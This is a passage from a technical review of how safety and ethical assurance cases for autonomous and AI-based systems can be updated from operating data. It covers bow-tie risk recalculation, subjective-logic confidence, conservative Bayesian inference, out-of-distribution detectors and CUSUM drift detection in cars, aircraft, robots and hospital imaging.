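Suppose the observers record nine failures in a month, and seven involve drip stands. The trials can no longer support the claim for patients who use drip stands. The hospital could narrow the claim to wards where few patients use them, and run new trials before using the robot on the other wards.

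### Tools that update the argument

Updating every affected claim by hand is slow, especially if the system changes often. *Accountable partial understanding* notes that an AI-based system can change through new prompts, tools or generated code, as well as new models. Several groups are therefore automating part of the work.

Abeywickrama and colleagues built a plugin for the nuclear inspection robot scenario. Engineers describe the robot in PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of events in a mathematical model. They also write properties to check, such as the probability that the robot enters a forbidden zone. Each time they save the properties file, the plugin runs PRISM, reads the results and regenerates the argument, with a separate supporting claim for each property. This avoids copying errors and keeps the argument consistent with the calculations. However, the team demonstrated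 the plugin on a model, not a physical robot, and engineers still had to add by hand the labels that would connect claims to monitors. If radiation in a real store rose more often than the model assumed, the plugin would not detect it.

*Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which the update can be fully automatic unless the requirements change. If they do, a person has to restate them in a controlled language. When engineers write the whole argument formally, software can also identify which parts a change has undermined, as *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) explains. Neither technique can show whether engineers chose the right requirements.

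Other tools take in operating data. Denney and Pai's prototype, AdvoCATE, imports measurements from simulations or external sensors and shows each indicator in green or red. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) also colours the claims in the argument and offers two rules for combining the colours. Under the strict rule, a claim turns red if any of its supporting claims is red. Under the permissive rule, one green supporting claim is enough to keep it from turning red. The strict rule is better when all the supporting claims have to be true, because the permissive rule could then hide a serious failure.

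These tools show that automatic updating is technically possible, but there is little experience of using it. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (Buysse, Tloul and colleagues, 2025), a study of robots that work alongside people, reports that practical applications of dynamic safety cases remain scarce.

### Whether revision discredits the original argument

Denney, Menzies and Pai's slides include the objection that if engineers have to update an argument after the system enters service, it was invalid to begin with. That is true of some updates. The possibility of a pedestrian ending up under a car existed long before the San Francisco crash, so a safety case that overlooked it was incomplete from the start. Correcting it later amounts to admitting a mistake, and the people who approved the system should ask what else they missed.

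Other updates follow a real change. A claim that a drone's route was free of obstacles could have been true until workers put up a crane. One could still object that the original safety argument was invalid, because *Safety Case Development* says the purpose of a safety case is to show that a system will be acceptably safe "throughout its life". An argument that relied on one survey to show this would indeed have been invalid. A better argument includes a claim that the operator will detect new obstacles and stop flying in time. The crane would then test that claim, and updating the map would be part of the plan.

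Dynamic assurance does not require constantly rewriting the assurance case. In the scheme on the slides, engineers estimate how many events will occur over a given number of missions and revise the estimate only if the count exceeds it. An operator could record whether each revision followed a change or an oversight. If one part of the argument repeatedly needs correcting because of oversights, the operator should rebuild it, and a regulator would have good reason to reopen the approval.

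### What indicators miss

Ratiu and colleagues point out that a claim can be false while its indicator looks fine, and that a large safety case has too many claims for each to have an indicator. They suggest monitoring the indicators themselves. If a crash happens and no lower-level indicator gave a warning, the set of indicators is inadequate. If new violations arrive before staff have analysed the last ones, the operator is falling behind and should take immediate precautions. Ratiu and colleagues had not yet validated these checks in practice.

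Claims that nobody wrote down are a harder problem. According to Koopman and Kane, UL 4600 treats anything outside the safety case as unrelated to safety by definition. This encourages developers to include everything relevant in the case, but it does not help with hazards they have not thought of. For example, an indicator for Cruise's cars could have counted successful pullovers after collisions, but it would not have revealed the danger of dragging someone before the San Francisco car did so.

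Habli argues that accidents are rarely total surprises. Somebody usually has the relevant information, but it is hard to find or analyse, or others give it low priority. Operators therefore need both indicators and open-ended sources such as complaints, incident reports and conversations with staff.

The hospital robot might give way perfectly and still cause trouble. When it stops for a patient, it could block the corridor for an emergency team. A patient with dementia might be frightened of it and turn back before the two are close enough to count as an encounter. Both indicators would stay within their thresholds. A nurse might notice these problems within a day, but the hospital can act only if she has someone to report them to.

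## Recalculating risk and confidence from operating data

When an indicator crosses its threshold, an operator knows that something needs attention, but not how much more dangerous the system has become or how far to trust the original claim. Denney and Pai recalculate the probability of an accident for their aircraft that steers itself along a runway. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Benjamin Herd and colleagues recalculate confidence in a claim that a car can detect traffic cones. Both teams have demonstrated their methods only on safety claims.

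### Bow-tie diagrams and barriers

Denney and Pai start from a bow-tie diagram, which shows how an accident could happen and the barriers, or measures that stop one event from leading to the next. The hazard is in the middle, with its possible causes on the left and the harm it could do on the right. According to the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Where did bowtie come from*, the diagram is a simplified combination of fault trees, which trace the causes of a failure, and event trees, which trace its effects. The oil and gas industry developed its practical use in the 1990s. Denney, Pai and Whiteside, in *Model-driven Development of Safety Architectures*, used these diagrams in the safety case for a fleet of small NASA drones that flew beyond their operators' line of sight.

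The taxiing example covers an aircraft moving at 25 knots at dusk, in low visibility, on a wet runway with no crosswind.

| Part of the diagram | In the taxiing example |
|---|---|
| Causes | The controller steers away from the centreline by mistake, or the centreline markings are not visible |
| Barriers before the hazard | A runtime monitor, a back-up controller, redundant equipment, and disengaging the camera-based steering |
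| Hazard | The aircraft is too far from the centreline |
| Barrier after the hazard | Emergency braking |
| Accident | The aircraft leaves the side of the runway |

Each barrier has an integrity, which is the probability that it works when needed. In the simplest case, where a single cause leads to the accident and the barriers fail independently, the calculation is a multiplication:

P(accident) = P(cause) × P(first barrier fails) × P(second barrier fails) × …

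Barriers fail far more often than accidents happen, so operators can learn about the rare event by counting the common ones.

### Updating a barrier's integrity

In the example, the camera-based steering disengaged correctly in 24 of 32 flight tests. Denney and Pai represent its integrity, p, by a Beta(α, β) distribution, a curve that gives more weight to some values between 0 and 1 than to others. They set α to the number of successes and β to the number of failures. The resulting distribution, Beta(24, 8), has a mean of α/(α + β) = 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.075.

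After deployment, the operator lets the steering disengage later than the safety case specified. Over the next ten operations in these conditions there are four failures, judged by the original requirement. Bayes' theorem says to multiply the earlier curve by the probability of the new results for each value of p:

p²³(1 − p)⁷ × p⁶(1 − p)⁴ = p²⁹(1 − p)¹¹

The result is Beta(30, 12), so the update adds six successes and four failures to the old counts. The mean falls to 30/42, or 0.714.

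Four failures also exceed this barrier's indicator limit of two in ten. That limit is slightly too lenient for the target of about 82.5% it is based on. Eight successes in ten is only 80%, so the operator would need nine to meet the target.

The estimate moves only a little because the 32 tests outweigh the ten operations. The calculation assumes that p is fixed, but the operator has just changed the practice that p depends on. If the change made the barrier worse, the old tests no longer reflect its performance, and including them hides part of the decline. The ten operations alone give a success rate of 60%. An operator looking for practical drift should therefore check the recent figure as well as the combined one.

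### From the barrier to the accident

The four failures are also evidence about the cause. Denney and Pai reason that the markings must have been invisible on those four occasions, or the aircraft would not have needed the barrier. They update the probability of invisible markings from Beta(10, 190) to Beta(14, 196), which raises it from 5% to 6.7%.

With both new means, the model behind the diagram gives a probability of 2.39 in 100,000 operations that the aircraft leaves the runway, up from 1.60. The risk ratio, which is the new figure divided by the approved one, is 1.49. The multiplication above explains most of this increase. Invisible markings are 1.33 times as likely as before and the barrier fails 1.14 times as often, which together give a ratio of 1.52. The full model gives slightly less, as one would expect if some overruns start with a controller fault, whose probability has not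 changed.

Aviation regulators commonly sort risks into broad categories of probability and severity. The overrun stays in the same "low" category after the update, so an operator who checked only the category would miss the change. Denney and Pai suggest following the risk ratio over time, because a steady rise is a sign of practical drift even if the category stays the same.

Next, the airport lets aircraft stray further from the centreline, so emergency braking starts later. Denney and Pai suppose that the braking now works about 96% of the time. The probability of an overrun rises to about 24 in 100,000, which is roughly fifteen times the original figure and above the approved level. The best argument for the method is that it can reveal such an increase before any accident happens. At the new rate, 1,000 operations would still pass without an overrun about 79% of the time.

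The numbers are illustrative and not all consistent. The starting risk of 1.60 in 100,000 is higher than the target of one in a million that Denney and Pai use elsewhere in the example, but they simply assume it was acceptable.

The inconsistent counting is a more serious problem. Denney and Pai count four of the ten operations as failures of the barrier and the other six as successes, but they update the probability of invisible markings as if the markings were invisible only four times. If the markings were invisible four times, the barrier was needed four times and failed every time, so its integrity should fall to 24/36, or 67%. If the barrier was needed in all ten operations, the markings were invisible ten times, and the probability of invisible markings should rise to 9.5%. The simple multiplication would give a risk ratio of about 1.8 in the first case and 2.2 in the second. A real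 operator would have to log when each barrier was needed, as well as when it failed.

The prototype software also passes on only the mean of each distribution. Beta(30, 12) is compatible with an integrity between roughly 57% and 84%, so a single risk ratio looks more precise than it is. Denney and Pai plan to carry this uncertainty through the whole calculation. They intend the method for use between missions, over the life of a fleet, and treat estimating risk within a single mission as a separate task.

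### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

Herd and colleagues keep the uncertainty visible. They use subjective logic, in which an opinion about a claim has three parts that add up to 1: belief that it is true, disbelief, and uncertainty, which is the part that the evidence has not yet settled. With r observations in favour of the claim and s against:

- belief = r / (r + s + W)
- disbelief = s / (r + s + W)
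- uncertainty = W / (r + s + W)

W controls how quickly uncertainty shrinks as evidence comes in, and is usually 2 for a claim that is either true or false. With no evidence, uncertainty is 1.

In tests, the cone detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106. These results give a belief of 0.9558, a disbelief of 0.0434 and an uncertainty of 0.0008. The uncertainty is tiny because the sample is large, but a large sample can still represent real roads poorly. The team therefore used their judgement to add more uncertainty for what they did not know about the data's quality.

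While the car drives, a monitor groups camera frames into windows of ten. A frame counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the nearby cones. For each window, the monitor computes an opinion about whether the detector is meeting the threshold. Ten frames without a violation give a belief of 0.83 and an uncertainty of 0.17. If one frame is a violation, belief is 0.75, disbelief is 0.08 and uncertainty is still 0.17.

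The team combines the claim with the window as follows:

new claim = ¬window ⊠ (old claim ⊕ window)

The symbol ⊕ stands for cumulative fusion, which in effect adds the two sets of counts. ¬ swaps belief and disbelief, turning the opinion that the detector is meeting the threshold into an opinion that it is not. ⊠ stands for a "refuting challenger", which moves some of the claim's belief to disbelief and leaves its uncertainty unchanged. The more violations a window contains, the more belief moves. This operator comes from an earlier paper, *Integrating Defeaters into Subjective Logic-Based Quantitative Assurance Arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2025).

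Herd and colleagues deliberately made the rule asymmetric. They regard a quiet period as weak evidence that accumulates slowly, and a violation as a safety signal that calls for prompt action. They also treat a violation as specific evidence against the claim rather than as a reason to be less sure either way. That is reasonable if the monitor is accurate, but raising uncertainty would make more sense if the monitor might be wrong.

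The team tested the rule in a driving simulator. In one scene the detector missed several cones, probably because they hid one another. Belief in the claim dropped at once and recovered slowly. Belief and uncertainty were both lower at the end of the run than at the start, because the team now had evidence that the detector performed worse than hoped. Belief grew in a stretch without violations, while some uncertainty remained in a short night-time stretch because there were too few frames. The rule behaved as its designers intended, but the simulation did not test whether it leads to better decisions.

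### What one violation does

The table below compares the rule with an ordinary Bayesian update of the kind Denney and Pai use. Both start from the cone detector's test results, without the uncertainty the team added by judgement. The calculation assumes that the share of belief that moves equals the window's disbelief, which is one twelfth when one frame in ten is bad.

| What happens after the tests | Ordinary Bayesian estimate | Belief under the penalty rule |
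|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.956 | 0.956 |
| One window with one bad frame | 0.956 | 0.876 |
| That window, then 443 clean ones | 0.984 | 0.956 |
| 443 clean windows, then that one | 0.984 | 0.902 |
| 50 windows with one bad frame each | 0.947 | 0.043 |

After more than 2,000 earlier observations, one bad frame hardly changes the Bayesian estimate. The arithmetic is correct, but this makes the estimate a poor warning signal. The penalty rule lowers belief immediately, and belief then takes 443 clean windows to recover.

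The drawback of this speed is that belief no longer estimates how often the detector works. In the last row, 90% of the new frames met the threshold, yet belief in the claim is only 0.043. An operator could not put that figure into a bow-tie diagram and get a sensible accident risk.

The penalty also makes the score depend on the order of events. *The Cumulative Rule for Belief Fusion* shows that fusion alone gives the same result regardless of the order in which evidence arrives, as a Bayesian update does. With the penalty, two cars with identical totals can get different scores because one had its bad frame last week and the other had it today. That difference may be useful for deciding which car to inspect first, but it would be hard to defend as a measure of which car is safer.

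Herd and colleagues see the two approaches as complementary, and the table supports this view. An operator could use the penalty rule to decide when to investigate and the Bayesian update to estimate the risk. The team also suggests acting only when a drop in confidence lasts for a minimum period, so that staff do not keep switching back and forth. Waiting would lose some of the speed that justified the penalty.

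### Independence and the right denominator

Denney and Pai treat taxi operations as independent trials with the same chance of success, but ten operations on one foggy evening, with the same worn markings, are closer to one trial than to ten. Herd and colleagues assume that their windows are independent and do not overlap. *Cumulative and Averaging Fission of Beliefs* (2007) likewise gives separate periods of observation as a case where cumulative fusion is suitable. But a car may spend several windows approaching the same row of cones, half hidden behind a lorry. If ten nearly identical frames amount to only one observation, a clean window should leave an uncertainty of 0.67, not 0.17. Herd and colleagues intend to model this correlation in later work.

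As in the taxiing example, it is also hard to decide what the cone monitor should count as a success. A frame with no cones in range counts as good, so driving along an empty road raises confidence that the car can detect cones. A frame in which the detector misses 40% of the cones also counts as good, although the detector missed only about 4% in the tests, so confidence in it could rise even if it became much worse. Operators can avoid these problems by counting only frames that contain cones and by choosing a threshold that matches the claim.

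Even correct totals can mislead if they mix easy and hard conditions. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, keep a separate opinion for each combination of weather and time of day, and update it by ordinary counting. If the car is 80% sure that it is raining, a failure adds 0.8 to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather. They first checked the method on simulated data with failure rates that they had set themselves, and it recovered those rates. They then applied it to an object detector and a public set of driving images:

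| Conditions | People detected | People missed | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.0833 |

The overall figure would badly mislead anyone planning to drive in fog at dawn, even though it looks almost certain. Twenty-two people are a small sample, and some may have been standing together in the same image. But if the cases were independent, a true rate of 65% would be very unlikely to produce only five detections. The operator could keep the car off the road in such conditions until there is more evidence.

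This approach depends on knowing the conditions. When the researchers wrongly assigned clear-weather results to fog, the detector's estimated performance in fog improved. A few errors were enough to cause this because there was little real fog data to outweigh them.

### Rare catastrophes and conservative Bayesian inference

Operating data may contain no deaths or other rare catastrophes. The result of a Bayesian calculation then depends heavily on the prior, the probability distribution that the assessor starts with. An assessor might be able to justify being 90% confident that the cars meet their safety goal, but not a complete distribution over every possible accident rate. Choosing a distribution for convenience adds assumptions that nobody has justified.

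Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by considering every prior that fits the assessor's limited statement and reporting the lowest confidence that any of them would give. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply it to driverless cars. Suppose that an assessor has prior confidence θ that the probability of a fatal accident per mile is no higher than a goal, ε. The company wants to claim a less demanding limit, p. After n miles without a death, the lowest justifiable confidence in that claim is:

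θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The formula describes the least favourable case that fits the assessor's beliefs, in which the cars either only just meet the goal or are only just worse than the claimed limit. These two possibilities are the hardest to tell apart from driving data.

In the United States, human drivers had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car is at least as safe, the 3/n rule requires 275 million miles without a death. If the company aimed to make the car a hundred times safer than human drivers, and the assessor starts out 90% confident that it succeeded, 69 million miles are enough to support the same claim. An assessor who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million. Good evidence from design and testing can therefore greatly reduce the driving required, but someone has to justify the initial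 90% confidence. No amount of driving would support a claim stricter than the company's goal, because the assessor's starting beliefs don't cover stricter limits.

With the 90% starting point, a single death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.56 billion under Zhao and colleagues' more general formula. After a death, the worst case is that cars meeting the goal are almost perfect, because the death would then be strong evidence that these cars had missed it. The result therefore depends on how close to perfect the assessor thinks a car could be. The figure of 1.56 billion assumes that no car can do better than one fatal accident in 10¹⁵ miles. If the limit is one in 10¹² miles, the requirement falls to about 920 million. Few people could say with authority which limit is right.

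Conservative inference also lets an assessor give old evidence partial weight when conditions change. This is less risky than counting it in full, as the taxiing example does, and less wasteful than discarding it. Zhao and colleagues consider a company that has driven 69 million miles without a death in one city and wants to make the same claim in another. If the assessor is certain that the new city is no more dangerous for the cars, the company needs no further driving. If the assessor is 99% confident of this, it needs about 19 million more miles, and at 80% it needs about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the original 69 million because the assessor has no separate reason to think that the cars meet their goal in the new city. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) adds such a reason in an example about moving from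 winter to summer driving, where 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones. The benefit levels off, so even a very long winter record would not make summer evidence unnecessary.

A "conservative" estimate of confidence is conservative only in a narrow sense, and it can be too optimistic if the records leave out something important. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study a safety monitor that can either intervene when it should not or fail to intervene when it should. If the log records only that a failure occurred, the assessor can regain 95% confidence after enough further successes. If the log also records the type of failure, the lowest justifiable confidence can drop to zero and stay there, however well the monitor performs afterwards. This happens when the assessor's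 starting beliefs allow for a good monitor that never makes that type of error. One such error rules that monitor out, and the remaining possibilities may all be bad.

The confidence of zero after billions of successes and one failure is a lower limit, not a best estimate. It shows that the starting beliefs were too weak to support any claim. When Salako and Muhammad add a minimum rate for each type of error, confidence can recover, but in one case this takes about a thousand times as many successes as a calculation from the less detailed log would require. Less detailed data can therefore make the result look more favourable, even when the assessor is trying to be cautious.

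Confidence drawn from operating data also depends on whether the trials are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that consecutive failures call for more additional testing than the same number of scattered failures. Salako and Muhammad show that if the assessor has even a slight doubt about independence, the lowest justifiable confidence rises at first as a run of successes grows, but later falls towards zero. This is because an extremely long clean record becomes easier to explain by an unbroken spell of easy conditions than by a reliable monitor. Operators can address this by seeking out varied conditions instead of simply adding miles.

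Denney and Pai have not yet combined conservative inference with their bow-tie model. They suggest that the risk ratio reduces the problem of rare events, because a comparison with the baseline may be more credible than an absolute probability. The ratio helps if the same error affects both the estimate and the baseline, but not if an accident is missing from the diagram, such as a car dragging someone it has already hit.

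### Whether confidence in an ethical claim can be a number

There is little evidence that numerical confidence works, even for safety. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a NASA report, found little to suggest that any proposed technique would give practising safety engineers trustworthy results. Proponents usually offered an example with a plausible answer instead of a controlled experiment or a study of past cases. The taxiing and cone-detection examples are also of this kind. *Defeater Cards* (2026) adds that people can manipulate confidence figures to create an illusion of rigour. With subjective logic, for instance, a team could change the result by adjusting the window length, the threshold or W.

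Some parts of an ethical claim are no harder to quantify than a safety claim. Suppose a taxi company promises that at least 90% of passengers in poorer districts will get a car within ten minutes. In a random sample of 500 requests, 460 meet the target. Starting from a Beta(1, 1) distribution, which treats every rate as equally likely, the company can be about 93% confident that it is keeping its promise. However, requests made on the same evening are not independent, and the sample leaves out people who have given up on the service or have no smartphone.

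That 93% is confidence in a statement about waiting times, not that the arrangement is fair. Residents may object that ten minutes is too long when richer districts wait only four. The formula can't be applied to the judgement that ten minutes is fair, because trips can't be counted as successes or failures of that judgement. The company could ask residents and report that 70% accept the arrangement, but that would measure agreement, not fairness. The other 30% might include every wheelchair user in the district, and their objection could be decisive.

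A probability can express a person's degree of belief without any counting, and people do hold moral views with more or less confidence. Asking each member of a review panel for a number might reveal disagreements that a vague discussion would hide, but averaging the answers would hide them again. Combining the average with the 93% would be worse, because excellent data on waiting times could then raise the score of an arrangement that the panel thought unjust.

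It is therefore sensible to express the factual claims that support an ethical claim in numbers and to keep the value judgement in words. The company would report how confident it is that it meets the waiting-time target. Separately, it would record who chose the target, what reasons they gave, which objections remain open and what would lead them to reconsider.

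## Detecting unfamiliar situations during operation

A car that drives into thick fog needs a runtime monitor, software that checks its inputs, state or outputs within seconds, because recalculating its risk from months of data would take too long. Other changes are more gradual. Hodge and colleagues contrast a sudden lighting failure in a warehouse with the slow growth of plants around a farm robot, and a monitor suited to one could easily miss the other. Researchers have tested nearly all of these monitoring methods on safety or technical accuracy, but hardly at all on ethical claims.

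### Checking the operational design domain

The simplest monitor compares current conditions with those the approval allows. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) sets out the safety argument for automated lorries that travel between freight hubs. The lorry has to measure each condition correctly, recognise when conditions put it outside its approved domain, and carry out a safe manoeuvre. One suggested indicator is how often the lorry fails to detect snowfall.

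A machine-learning model can fail even when the system is inside its domain. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector for European roads. A Chinese sign is outside the domain, while a rare European sign is inside it but may appear in too few training images for the model to learn it. The model may also have failed to learn another sign because of the settings its developers chose. Checking the car's location and the weather would not reveal that the model had failed to learn a sign. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which concerns aircraft that land by camera, adds that engineers often use machine learning because they cannot fully specify the operating conditions.

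### Out-of-distribution detection and uncertainty

An out-of-distribution detector scores each input on how much it differs from the model's training data. If the score crosses a threshold, the detector triggers a response, such as a call for human help or a switch to a more limited mode.

Some detectors measure how far an input is from the classes the system knows. A neural network turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, and the detector measures their distance from the average for the nearest known class, relative to the usual spread. Suppose one feature averages 10 for cats, with a standard deviation of 2. An image with a value of 17 is 3.5 standard deviations away, so a detector with a threshold of 3 would flag it. Engineers can set the threshold using only familiar images, for example by choosing one that flags 5% of them.

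Other detectors use the model's uncertainty. A classifier assigns a probability to each class it was trained on, and the detector flags the input if even the highest probability is low. Engineers can also train several versions of a model and measure how much the predictions vary. Hodge and colleagues consider such estimates useful for testing but not good enough for most safety-critical systems in operation.

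Li, Lu and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that neither approach measures unfamiliarity. A model trained on thousands of cats may still be uncertain about a blurred photograph of one, while a model trained only on cats and dogs may label an aeroplane as a dog with high confidence. In one experiment, they trained a model on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A distance-based detector had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance, because training had not required the model to learn the features that distinguish dogs from cats.

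They also trained a separate classifier on examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which an operator could not do for situations that have not happened yet. Even this classifier could not fully separate the two groups in the harder datasets. Choosing the features that best revealed one kind of unfamiliar image made the detector worse at finding other kinds. A good benchmark result is therefore weak evidence that a detector will recognise the next unfamiliar situation.

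The response to an alarm can also raise a question of fairness. If a hospital tool withholds its prediction whenever a patient looks unusual, it may do so most often for groups with few patients in the training data. The tool might avoid errors but leave those patients with a poorer service.

### Disagreement between models

A second model can check the first one's output without access to its workings, which matters for hospitals that buy commercial products. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, tested this on 2,919 brain scans. Five models with different designs looked for bleeding in each scan, and the share that agreed with the main product indicated how far a radiologist should trust its answer.

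*Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) found that warnings improved accuracy whenever the product reported a bleed. When the product reported no bleed and bleeds were rare, the false alarms often outweighed the benefit. The monitor's performance also differed by gender, age and race, so a hospital would have to check both the monitor and the product for fairness.

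Agreement is reassuring only if the models tend to make different mistakes. The monitor usually failed on scans that radiologists also find hard, such as those with very subtle bleeding. Similarly, two cameras behind one dirty windscreen may agree and both be wrong.

### ReSonAte: estimating risk while the system runs

An alarm does not show how dangerous the situation is. ReSonAte, a method that Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021) describe in *ReSonAte*, combines several warnings into an estimate of risk. Like Denney and Pai's method, it uses a bow-tie diagram, but it updates the risk during a journey instead of between missions. It has three kinds of input:

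- known faults, such as a failed radar
- the environment, such as the amount of rain
- the outputs of monitors, including detectors for blurred or blocked cameras and an out-of-distribution detector.

The main example is a simulated car that might hit a pedestrian or another vehicle. The first barrier is the machine-learning software that steers and controls speed, and the second is emergency braking that relies on radar. For each type of obstruction, the calculation is:

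collision rate = rate of obstructions × P(driving software fails) × P(braking fails)

ReSonAte then adds the results for pedestrians and vehicles. The probabilities depend on the current conditions. The team estimated them from simulations in which only one type of obstruction could occur. If a barrier failed in k of n scenes, they estimated its failure probability as (k + 1)/(n + 2). A barrier that never failed in ten scenes therefore has an estimated failure probability of 1/12, or about 8%, instead of zero.

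Suppose a vehicle blocks the road once a minute and the driving software handles this safely 40% of the time, leaving 0.6 unsafe approaches a minute. In the simulations, emergency braking worked about 83% of the time with little or no rain, which gives 0.6 × 0.17, or about 0.10 collisions a minute. In the heaviest rain it worked only about 6% of the time, which raises the rate to 0.57.

The team compared ReSonAte's estimates with the collisions in 608 simulated scenes. The estimates fitted the results better than a fixed rate of 0.829 collisions a minute did, by 30.9 units of log-likelihood, a standard measure of fit. This was a demanding comparison because the team had calculated the fixed rate from the same results. However, ReSonAte overestimated high risks. When it estimated three collisions a minute, the actual rate averaged about 1.8.

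Calculating the risk took 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that supplied the inputs lengthened each processing cycle from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds. At 25 mph, a car travels about 2.4 metres in 0.217 seconds. In one scene, the car crashed 11 seconds after the researchers brightened the camera images, so any response to a warning had at most 11 seconds to work.

The prototype crashed almost once a minute, which gave the team plenty of failures to learn from. A car fit for public roads would provide far fewer, so Hartsell and colleagues suggest searching for rare, dangerous combinations in simulation. ReSonAte also relies on the assumptions that the environmental conditions are known and that the barriers fail independently of one another under any given set of conditions.

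### Detecting a change in a stream of results

A model can get worse without any single input looking strange. A cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations from a target until they are too large to dismiss as chance. For an upward change, the calculation each day is:

new sum = max(0, old sum + today's result − target − allowance)

The allowance stops ordinary variation from building up, and the test raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a set limit. A second sum tracks downward changes in the same way.

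In *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points*, Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2024) tried the test on a model that detects breast cancer in mammograms. They gave it 100 cancer-free examinations a day, and it correctly cleared 83.7% on average (standard deviation 2.5 percentage points). After they applied a noise filter to the images, the average rose to 87.6%.

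With an allowance of 1.25 points, an average day after the change adds 87.6 − 83.7 − 1.25 = 2.65 points. The sum goes from 2.65 to 5.30, 7.95 and 10.60, so it passes a limit of 10 on the fourth day, three days after the first changed result. The simulations gave similar delays:

| Allowance (points) | Limit (points) | Average delay (days) | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 10 | 3.1 | 285 days |
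| 1.25 | 12.5 | 4.1 | 990 days |
| 2.5 | 10 | 7.1 | 14,979 days |
| 2.5 | 12.5 | 8.9 | No false alarms occurred |

Raising the limit from 10 to 12.5 adds one day of delay and makes false alarms less than a third as frequent. This is usually worthwhile, because the delay grows roughly in proportion to the limit while the time between false alarms grows much faster. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives an exponential lower bound on that time for a standard form of the test. The figure of 14,979 days (41 years) between false alarms is much less certain than it looks, because it comes from about four false alarms in 60,000 simulated days.

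A hospital with many models needs stricter settings than a hospital with one. If each of the Mayo Clinic's 17 radiology algorithms had a false alarm every 285 days, staff would face one about every 17 days. Prathapan has also presented AIM-CU, a tool that calculates suitable settings and the likely delay from the false-alarm rate a hospital will accept.

In this case the alarm would have followed an apparent improvement, since the model was clearing more healthy patients. The alarm would still be worth investigating, because a filter that removes noise could also remove signs of cancer.

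The experiment assumed that the hospital knew at once which patients were free of cancer, but true outcomes are often known much later. Results for a model that predicts readmission within 30 days are complete only after 30 days, so a four-day delay becomes 34. A later study, *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2026), tracked the share of scans that the model called negative, which can be measured without confirmed diagnoses. The test detected a shift of 1.5 standard deviations in five days on average, with 293 days between false alarms. But this share could also change because healthier patients came for screening, and it could stay the same if extra missed cancers and extra false positives cancelled out.

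There has been one early attempt to use CUSUM for fairness. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) used it to monitor the gap in error rates between groups of synthetic patients. False alarms and missed changes depended far more on which patients the simulation happened to generate than on the disease, so a threshold tuned on one set of patients did not transfer to another.

### Why most alarms can be false

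Researchers often report a detector's false-alarm rate when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the cases it is meant to find. *Trust The Typical* (2026) uses this measure for detectors of harmful prompts to language models. Even a low rate can produce many false alarms if genuine cases are rare.

Suppose that a car's detector catches 95% of unfamiliar images and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones, and that one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar. Out of 100,000 images:

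- 100 are unfamiliar, and the detector flags 95 of them
- 99,900 are familiar, and the detector flags 4,995 of them.

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, or 1.9%, are genuine. For half of them to be genuine, the detector would have to flag no more than about 0.1% of familiar images. Engineers could require three alarms in a row. This would cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.0125% if errors in successive images were independent, but they rarely are, as with the traffic-cone detector.

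How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what the system does in response. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, studied simulated robot arms that could stop and start a task again. In simplified form, the highest false-alarm rate worth accepting is:

p/(1 − p) × time saved per failure ÷ time lost per false alarm

If 10% of attempts would fail, stopping each one early saves a minute, and a needless restart wastes five minutes, monitoring saves time overall only if false alarms interrupt fewer than about 2.2% of the attempts that would have succeeded. With the values used in the study, the limit was only 2.0% to 3.3%, even for a detector that spotted every failure immediately. With one real monitor, tuned for a false-alarm rate of 5%, completing a task took more resources than it did with no intervention. Standard measures of accuracy and timing had favoured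 the monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons, but in 15 tests of the resources used, none of them did better than never intervening.

In every failure in the study, a robot ran out of time, and nobody could get hurt. If a missed failure could injure someone, a much higher false-alarm rate might be worthwhile, provided people still took the alarms seriously.

### What the detectors still miss

Hodge and colleagues warn against treating a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety. If a detector is right 99% of the time, the 1% of cases it gets wrong may be the ones that lead to an accident. Not every unfamiliar input is dangerous, either. They describe a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. A black ceiling may trigger an alarm, although its colour is irrelevant to avoiding people. An ideal detector would respond only to differences that matter for the task.

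Inputs that closely resemble the training data but call for a different action remain especially difficult to detect. Hodge and colleagues also found that few papers report how long a detector takes to run, and even fewer give the longest time it could take. Most research looks at the effect of unfamiliar data on a single component, not on the whole system.

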